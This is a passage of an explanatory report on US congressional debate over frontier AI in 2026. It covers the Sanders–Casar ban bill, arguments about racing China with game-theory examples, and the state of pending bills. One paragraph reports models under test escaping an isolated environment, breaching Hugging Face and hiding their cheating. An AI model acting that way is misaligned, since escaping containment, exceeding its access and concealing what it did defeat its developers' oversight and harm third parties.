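Progressives want to control the industry directly. Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote on 4 November 2026 that the new Congress should begin by pausing advanced AI development, regulating an "out-of-control industry" and banning superintelligence. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, endorsed her proposals the next day.

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed in June that the government take a 50% stake in the major AI companies through a public fund because, he said, they had built their models from the public's writing, art and online posts. Trump was also planning to discuss federal stakes with AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Under Sanders's plan, the president might nominate the public's representatives on company boards, with Senate approval, so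 a plan from the left could bring the companies and the White House closer together.

Supporters of federal standards prefer general rules that industry could accept. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte in June 2026. She said it would address threats to security, safety and jobs without smothering innovation. In return for federal rules, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats' AI commission, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, also wanted federal legislation but refused to support the draft on the day it came out, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but wanted broader agreement first.

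In the June 2023 speech, Schumer made the clearest case for limiting the burden on industry, arguing that forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would stifle innovation and help foreign adversaries. This caution has since become less common among party leaders. On 14 September 2026, the Democrats' House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive congressional action immediately" and cited AI leaders' own calls for "slowing things down". Jeffries did not say which rules Congress should pass, and Basu found no agreed Democratic program on AI.

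### American speeches in an international comparison

Hand-picked quotations can make a faction look larger than it is. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) avoids this by drawing on 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for AI-related terms in each language, followed by screening with a language model, narrowed these to 5,317 speeches about AI and work. The model, which was given the text without the speaker's party, also recorded whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker favored. In a check of 538 speeches, it agreed with a human coder about relevance 97.8% of the time.

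Support for AI adoption, infrastructure and innovation ("enablement and investment") made up 55.2% of the responses politicians proposed, against 21.8% for regulation and restriction. Among speeches with a clear view of AI's effects, about nine in ten from radical-left parties described a threat to work. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described an opportunity in roughly 80–86% of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally and leaned towards enablement. American speeches as a whole described opportunity far more often than threat.

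Sacks, Johnson, Ansari and Casar fit the international pattern. Hawley and Bannon don't, because radical-right parties elsewhere mostly side with the mainstream right on AI and work. But Chueri and Törnberg studied jobs, not licences or tests for frontier models, and a politician may welcome AI in offices while wanting strict controls on the most capable systems. Their focus on lower houses leaves out speeches on the Senate floor, and they sorted whole parties into families, so Casar's speeches count with those of moderate Democrats. Their data end five months before the laboratory leaders' warnings of September 2026.

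Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government spoke more of opportunity and enablement than parties in opposition, even after accounting for party family, country and year. Schumer gave his speech under a Democratic president and Jeffries gave his under a Republican one, so losing the White House may explain some of the difference between them. AI also became far more capable in those three years.

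### When a president departs from the text

Platforms and plans record what a party's leaders could agree to publish, but they don't show what its members will do when a president changes course. In the July 2025 Action Plan, the White House wrote that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. Earlier that month, the Senate had struck a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. Seventeen Republican governors had urged congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. In December, Trump nevertheless ordered officials to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them.

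In the opinion essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that Trump sided with industry lobbyists against voters and his party's elected leaders. The administration could reply that the laws it was targeting were not "prudent". That word left Trump free to decide which state laws to attack, and Republicans who had opposed the moratorium had to choose between their earlier position and their president.

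Democrats have not faced that choice since their leaders began calling for a slowdown, because they have not held the presidency. Their speeches also don't show how they would respond to donors who objected. Politicians have good reason to keep such objections private, so campaign spending and votes are better evidence of the objections' effect.

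## The case for slowing down and the case for racing China

Politicians on both sides of this debate expect frontier AI to become extremely powerful. They disagree about whether the greater danger is an AI system that its developers cannot control or a Chinese system more capable than any American one.

### The case for slowing down

People who want to slow down believe that developers are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it. They argue that if this continues, a future system could kill enormous numbers of people or take power from governments. Because a company that stopped alone would only lose its place to competitors, they say governments must stop all the companies at once, until there is good evidence that going further is safe.

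In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed the letter. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

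The group returned in October 2025 with a broader demand, as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported. Its new statement, reproduced by the Center for AI Safety, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letter had instead proposed a minimum length for the pause.

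The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Seven former members of Congress, from both parties, also signed. The list is good evidence that the idea appeals to people on the left and the right, but former members cannot vote on a bill, and signing a short statement does not commit anyone to supporting a particular law.

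The claim about control gained support in 2026. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than a thousand AI agents took part, looking for the answers to an assignment, and that they tried to hide their cheating. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. These incidents show that leading developers can fail to contain their own models, but not how likely such failures are to end in a global catastrophe, which is a much harder question.

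Company leaders have accepted part of the argument for slowing down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said there that the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seem too great to delay. Senator Bernie Sanders's office had already complained that none of the companies promising to halt dangerous work had taken meaningful steps to do so.

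### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to put the prohibition into law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary issued with their announcement on 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By 23 September, when they unveiled the bill, they had narrowed this to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it compares with people at other tasks.

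The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Companies would also have to stop developing advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, they would have to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a legal action forcing them to dissolve.

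Some people in the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

The most disputed part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If Alder Systems, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, had a model that did much of its researchers' work, the company would break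 the law by keeping the model on its own servers, even if it never sold access.

Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors themselves said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Criminal penalties would apply to people who broke the law recklessly as well as those who did so on purpose. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. But one of his main aims is to stop AI from building better AI. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" on that alone, which he thought some Republicans might support.

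Blaze Media's *Bern notice* raises a conservative objection to the new department. It treats the dangers as serious but warns that officials could make political choices about which advanced systems may proceed. The pause would be a general rule, but officials would decide approvals company by company, so a company's relations with the executive could matter more than under a disclosure law such as California's SB 53.

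Some people who share the sponsors' concern want a milder law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed a milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would require the Energy Department to set up a program to evaluate advanced AI.

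### The case for racing China

Supporters of racing argue that the country with the best AI will dominate the world economically and militarily. They say China will keep developing the technology whatever Congress does, so a law that slows American companies will only help China catch up. They consider Chinese dominance more dangerous than moving quickly.

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that he also promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created* reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that worries about control were "not a reason to pause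 its further development".

Democrats have used the argument too, as Schumer did in 2023 when he opposed forcing companies to reveal their algorithms. Companies have used it when it suited them. In March 2025, OpenAI cited competition with China when it urged the White House to shield AI developers from state laws. Eighteen months later, Altman asked the Security Council for safeguards. The two requests are compatible if OpenAI expects international rules to bind its Chinese rivals.

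Opponents of a ban also point to what people would lose by waiting. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), said in response to the Sanders–Casar announcement that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. His account supports the claim that restrictions on American models can lead users to choose Chinese ones, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a pause in training, which would leave existing models available.

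Whether China would slow down is uncertain. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's UN ambassador called for stronger regulation but accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". A government can easily make such statements without acting on them. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, therefore wants an agreement that includes "basic inspections".

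Sanders compares such an agreement to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan reached with Mikhail Gorbachev. An AI agreement would probably be harder to verify. Inspectors could count missiles, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, and a data center training a forbidden model may look much like one serving customers.

### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study why developers might take risks that they would all prefer to avoid. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be harmless if it wins. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

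A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds losing. If its enmity is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, that level is 0.5. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. It can expect the same payoff if it lets the leader win (0.5 × 0.6), so it has no reason to make that cut. With the same lead at full enmity, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

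Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams to a race can also increase the danger. American companies are racing one another, but the argument for racing China treats the United States as a single competitor. If Alder Systems slows down alone, it loses ground to its American rivals as well as to China. If a rule slowed all American companies, it would lose ground only to foreign competitors.

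Their most surprising finding is that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. In more recent work by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities instead make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's two firms keep choosing how fast to advance. Inspections are more useful to competitors who can respond when a rival speeds up.

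### A worked example with two countries

A simpler calculation shows what the dispute depends on. In it, two countries each choose to be careful or to race. The winner gets 100 points and the loser gets 20, but both get 0 if there is a disaster. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time.

Suppose there is no risk of disaster if both countries are careful, a 10% risk if one races and a 30% risk if both do. A country that races alone then expects 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 82.8 points. The table gives a country's expected points for each combination of choices, first at these risks and then at risks of 40% and 70%.

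| Risk of disaster (one races / both race) | Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 30% | Careful | 60 | 25.2 |
| 10% / 30% | Race | 82.8 | 42 |
| 40% / 70% | Careful | 60 | 16.8 |
| 40% / 70% | Race | 55.2 | 18 |

At the lower risks, each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 42 points each, although they would have got 60 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust cannot solve it, because a country certain that its rival will be careful still gains 22.8 points by racing. An agreement would need a penalty large enough, and inspections reliable enough, to cancel that gain.

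At the higher risk levels, a country does best by copying its rival, though racing against a racer is only slightly better than being careful. A country should therefore be careful if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will be too. Inspections could then be enough to keep both sides careful without any penalty, since neither wants to race if the other is careful.

With these payoffs, if one side is careful, the other does better by racing unless racing alone creates a disaster risk of about 35% or more. This very high threshold helps explain why *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

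The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster, so that the loser also gets 0, racing is the better choice even at risks of 40% and 70%. Racing scores 54 points against 50 for being careful if the rival is careful, and 15 against 6 if the rival races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which governments see coming second as infinitely bad and find it rational to dismantle their safeguards.

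Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than a Chinese victory could instead score a disaster at −300 and losing the race at 20. Being careful then scores higher than racing even at the original risks of 10% and 30%, whether the rival is careful (60 against 52.8) or races (−4.8 against −48). Two senators could therefore agree on the probability of disaster and still vote differently because one fears China more.

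The example also treats the rival's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), object that racing makes the other side more likely to race. They also think that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and conclude that racing is not in a country's own interest. If they are right, a country is unlikely to get the 82.8 points for racing against a careful rival, because the rival will soon race too. The choice is then closer to one between 60 points for slowing down and 42 for racing.

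### How large the American lead is

Trump's claim of a large lead is in tension with the claim that the country must not slow down, because the further ahead American companies are, the more time they can spend on testing without losing first place.

The United States appears to have a large lead over China in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Horinger is one of China's largest data centers, but comparing two sites does not measure the gap between the countries' total computing power. Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad.

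The American lead in models is much smaller. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the top open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Open-weight models are an imperfect measure of the gap because laboratories in both countries keep some of their models private.

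These figures support some forms of restraint better than others. Testing each model for 30 or 60 days before release would use up part of a lead of several months. A pause with no end date, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, would eventually use up all of it unless China also stopped or ran short of chips. To address this problem, the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Casar nevertheless argues that a compulsory American pause need not wait for an international agreement, and he attributes the opposing view partly to the technology industry.

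### One argument, two chip policies

Politicians who agree that the United States must stay ahead of China can still disagree about whether to sell it chips. Supporters of tighter controls see advanced chips as the input China most lacks. Senators from both parties sponsored the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), whose full title refers to restricting "weaponizable" technology for "high-risk actors". A broader bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 321, would ban exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, with criminal penalties. Amodei has called for both strict chip controls and slower development. These positions are compatible because controls that hold China back would give American companies more time for safety work.

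Supporters of chip sales also cite competition with China. They argue that exports fund American chipmakers' research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Nvidia profits from the sales, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but does not make it wrong. In December 2025, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China while describing AI as a race that the United States had to win.

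The gap in computing power supports the case for controls in the short run, because Chinese companies cannot quickly replace the chips they are denied. Huang's argument is about a longer period, in which Chinese manufacturers might catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, controls can lengthen the American lead, which lets the leader be more careful, but they may also increase enmity by making Beijing more determined not to lose. If the lead doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5.

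## Votes and bills in Congress

The best-known vote on AI in Congress came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Taken alone, the vote is strong evidence against the claim that positions on AI follow party lines, but the negotiations before it were much closer.

### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans put the moratorium into their main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, in May 2025. The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that eased the use of AI, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, with two Republicans and every Democrat who voted opposing it. Members never voted on the moratorium separately.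 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

Senate Republicans used budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions with only an incidental effect on federal money. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new money for broadband and AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing those laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also endangered the $42 billion that Congress had set aside for broadband in 2021.

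Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying that it could still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. She then joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the moratorium.

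Striking the moratorium took 51 votes, so the 47 Democrats needed four Republicans. They had Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins of Maine, and were looking for a fourth. Once defeat seemed certain, senators who supported the moratorium had little to gain by voting to keep it. Cruz voted to strike the provision he had written, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. The 99 votes to strike are therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have accepted the five-year version if Blackburn had continued to support it.

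### Later attempts at preemption

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, explored putting preemption into the annual defense bill and Trump publicly urged Congress to do so. Democrats and a number of Republicans objected. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for it, and nine days later Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws.

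The White House returned to Congress in March 2026 with a framework for a national AI law. It asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burdened AI and to stop states from regulating how developers build models. States would have kept their general child-protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The White House also asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules.

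The most developed proposal in Congress was the June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The freeze is meant to avoid fragmented rules, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two industry associations backed the draft, while Public Citizen and the labor federation AFL-CIO were among the groups that scrutinized its preemption clause. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

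In July Obernolte and Trahan moved their frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override of state law. The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The override would still have covered the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published a revision that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, making the federal rules a floor that states could exceed instead of a ceiling.

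The Democratic victory probably explains part of this retreat, because Trahan no longer needs a Republican majority to bring the bill to a vote. But she and Obernolte had already narrowed the override in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not yet signed on to the November changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

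### The main bills and drafts

The FRONTIER Act covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places more duties on larger developers. Alder Systems, the hypothetical developer, would fall into the middle tier if it had received $60 million in revenue and spent $1.2 billion on AI development over the past three years. That tier begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. The company would have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly independent audit. Like even the smallest frontier developers, it would also have to publish a report on each new model it deployed.

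Alder would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization with access to its unredacted records if its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its spending exceeded $10 billion. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines catastrophic risk as a model contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced that risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test is loose enough that two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

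Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill may not cover the breach that prompted it. It applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to customers, but OpenAI's breach began in a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

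Hawley prefers to make companies pay for damage. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to extend the federal anti-hacking law to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This puts Hawley at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted.

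Cantwell's framework of 7 October is a set of principles rather than a bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists six: federal safety standards; continuous testing and independent audits; transparency and accountability; public-private partnerships; protections for children and workers, with human oversight of important decisions; and international cooperation. The last includes a direct line to China for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War "red phone".

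On the day Trahan published her revision, two Democrats and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The table compares these proposals.

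| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main duty | Enforcer | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Commerce Department; federal and participating state attorneys general | Bars new state duties on the same subjects |
| FRONTIER revision, November 2026 | Trahan (D) | Adds wider incident reporting and audits of AI that helps build AI | No change reported | Overrides only weaker laws |
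| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency | Federal government, through penalties and emergency powers | States may go further |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Ability to shut systems down; incident reports | Homeland Security Department | Lieu opposes a federal ceiling |
| CLAIM Act draft | Trahan (D) | Liability for harmful conduct by AI systems | Courts, through lawsuits | No override |
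| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Reasonable safeguards against hacking | Prosecutors; federal and state attorneys general | State attorneys general may sue under it |
| Cantwell principles | Cantwell (D) | Federal standards, audits before release, incident reports | NIST to write the standards | Cantwell opposes a broad override |

The sponsors mostly fit the prediction drawn from Jacobson and colleagues' study that licensing would divide the parties more than disclosure. The proposals to make AI companies get permission to operate come from the left. They include the Sanders–Casar ban and Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal charters, under which Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The kill-switch bill fits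 less well, because Moran supports a power far more drastic than disclosure.

The proposals also differ in how much discretion they would give officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The secretary would also appoint the new under secretary who would write the rules and license the verifiers, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's request for no new rule-writing body.

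Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill with a tighter limit. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. The argument for letting the secretary act first is that a dangerous model could do damage before a court ruled.

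### Bills that never reach a vote

Most AI bills fail without a recorded vote. Eleven bills drawn from the Obernolte–Trahan draft cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," said Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley.

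Party leaders choose what members vote on. The speaker controls the House floor through the Rules Committee, and the Senate majority leader has the first right to call up bills, as FOX 5 DC's *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?* (2026) explains. Leaders have good reason to avoid bills that split their own party, so the voting record will contain many party-line results and landslides, but few of the splits within a party that would count against the claim that party predicts position.

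The AI measure that did advance in the Senate after the election had substantial support from both parties, but it dealt with electricity rather than AI models. On 9 November, senators voted 73–25 to take up an energy permitting bill that includes protections for consumers against data-center costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Given the size of the parties, at least 20 Democrats and 26 Republicans must have voted yes.

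Sponsorship fills some of the gap in the record, though members risk little by it. In November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, out of 435 House members, and no member has had to choose between that bill and the president's wishes.

### Chip controls in the defense bill

Export controls have come much closer to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the only lawmaker whose consent negotiators still needed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing people familiar with the talks.

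The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centers. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips, such as location checks. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would have American officials negotiate with allies first and then impose controls on foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. After negotiators softened the bill, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so.

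As introduced, the OVERWATCH Act gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A president can veto a joint resolution, so blocking a licence the White House wanted would have required a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A flat ban on Blackwell-class chips is stronger because it gives officials no discretion over them, though officials would still decide case by case who may buy the H200.

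Chip restrictions have support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January, and House leaders of both parties want chip restrictions in the final defense bill. Critics include the columnist Todd Tiahrt, who argued for a bill without provisions that could harm the chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt, 2026). In early December, negotiators expected to publish the final text within days. Congress still had to pass it, and the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage.

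In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, a proposal by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, that would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. The White House backed Nvidia's campaign, and negotiators took the measure out of that year's defense bill. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

Republicans controlled both chambers in both years, so a change of party cannot explain why chip controls got further in 2026. Nvidia's standing in Congress had fallen after a November scandal that led to Jensen Huang briefly losing his job as chief executive. The new measures also require less from Trump, who has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The comparison suggests that a company's relationships matter, but it does not separate their effect from that of other factors.

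### What the new majorities can pass

Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027. According to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, a recount on 3 December gave them their 260th House seat, and two Louisiana runoffs are scheduled for 12 December. Minnesota's canvassing board was due to certify the recounted seat on 8 December. Republicans hold 173 seats and are favorites in both runoffs, which would give them 175. Law firms' bulletins from November list lower Democratic totals because several races were still open. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the bill.

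| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 (17%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |

For each Senate Democrat who defects, a bill's sponsors need one more Republican vote. If six Democrats rejected a bill as too weak, sponsors would need ten Republicans to end debate and 17 to override a veto. In the House, Jeffries, the likely speaker, could lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill.

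A moderate AI bill could plausibly win four Republican senators. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favors strong AI rules, names Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana as leading the Republican push to act (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Winning eleven would be much harder because they would have to defy a president of their own party, and Wiblin expects that this would require weakening the rules. Trump has opposed binding AI rules and said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", though he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (KJZZ's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026)).

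Must-pass bills are harder to veto, since a veto would also block soldiers' pay or agencies' budgets. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him with large majorities from both parties. Democrats could therefore attach incident reporting or stricter chip controls to the next defense bill, if enough Republicans agreed to let the whole bill through the Senate.

### Oversight without new laws

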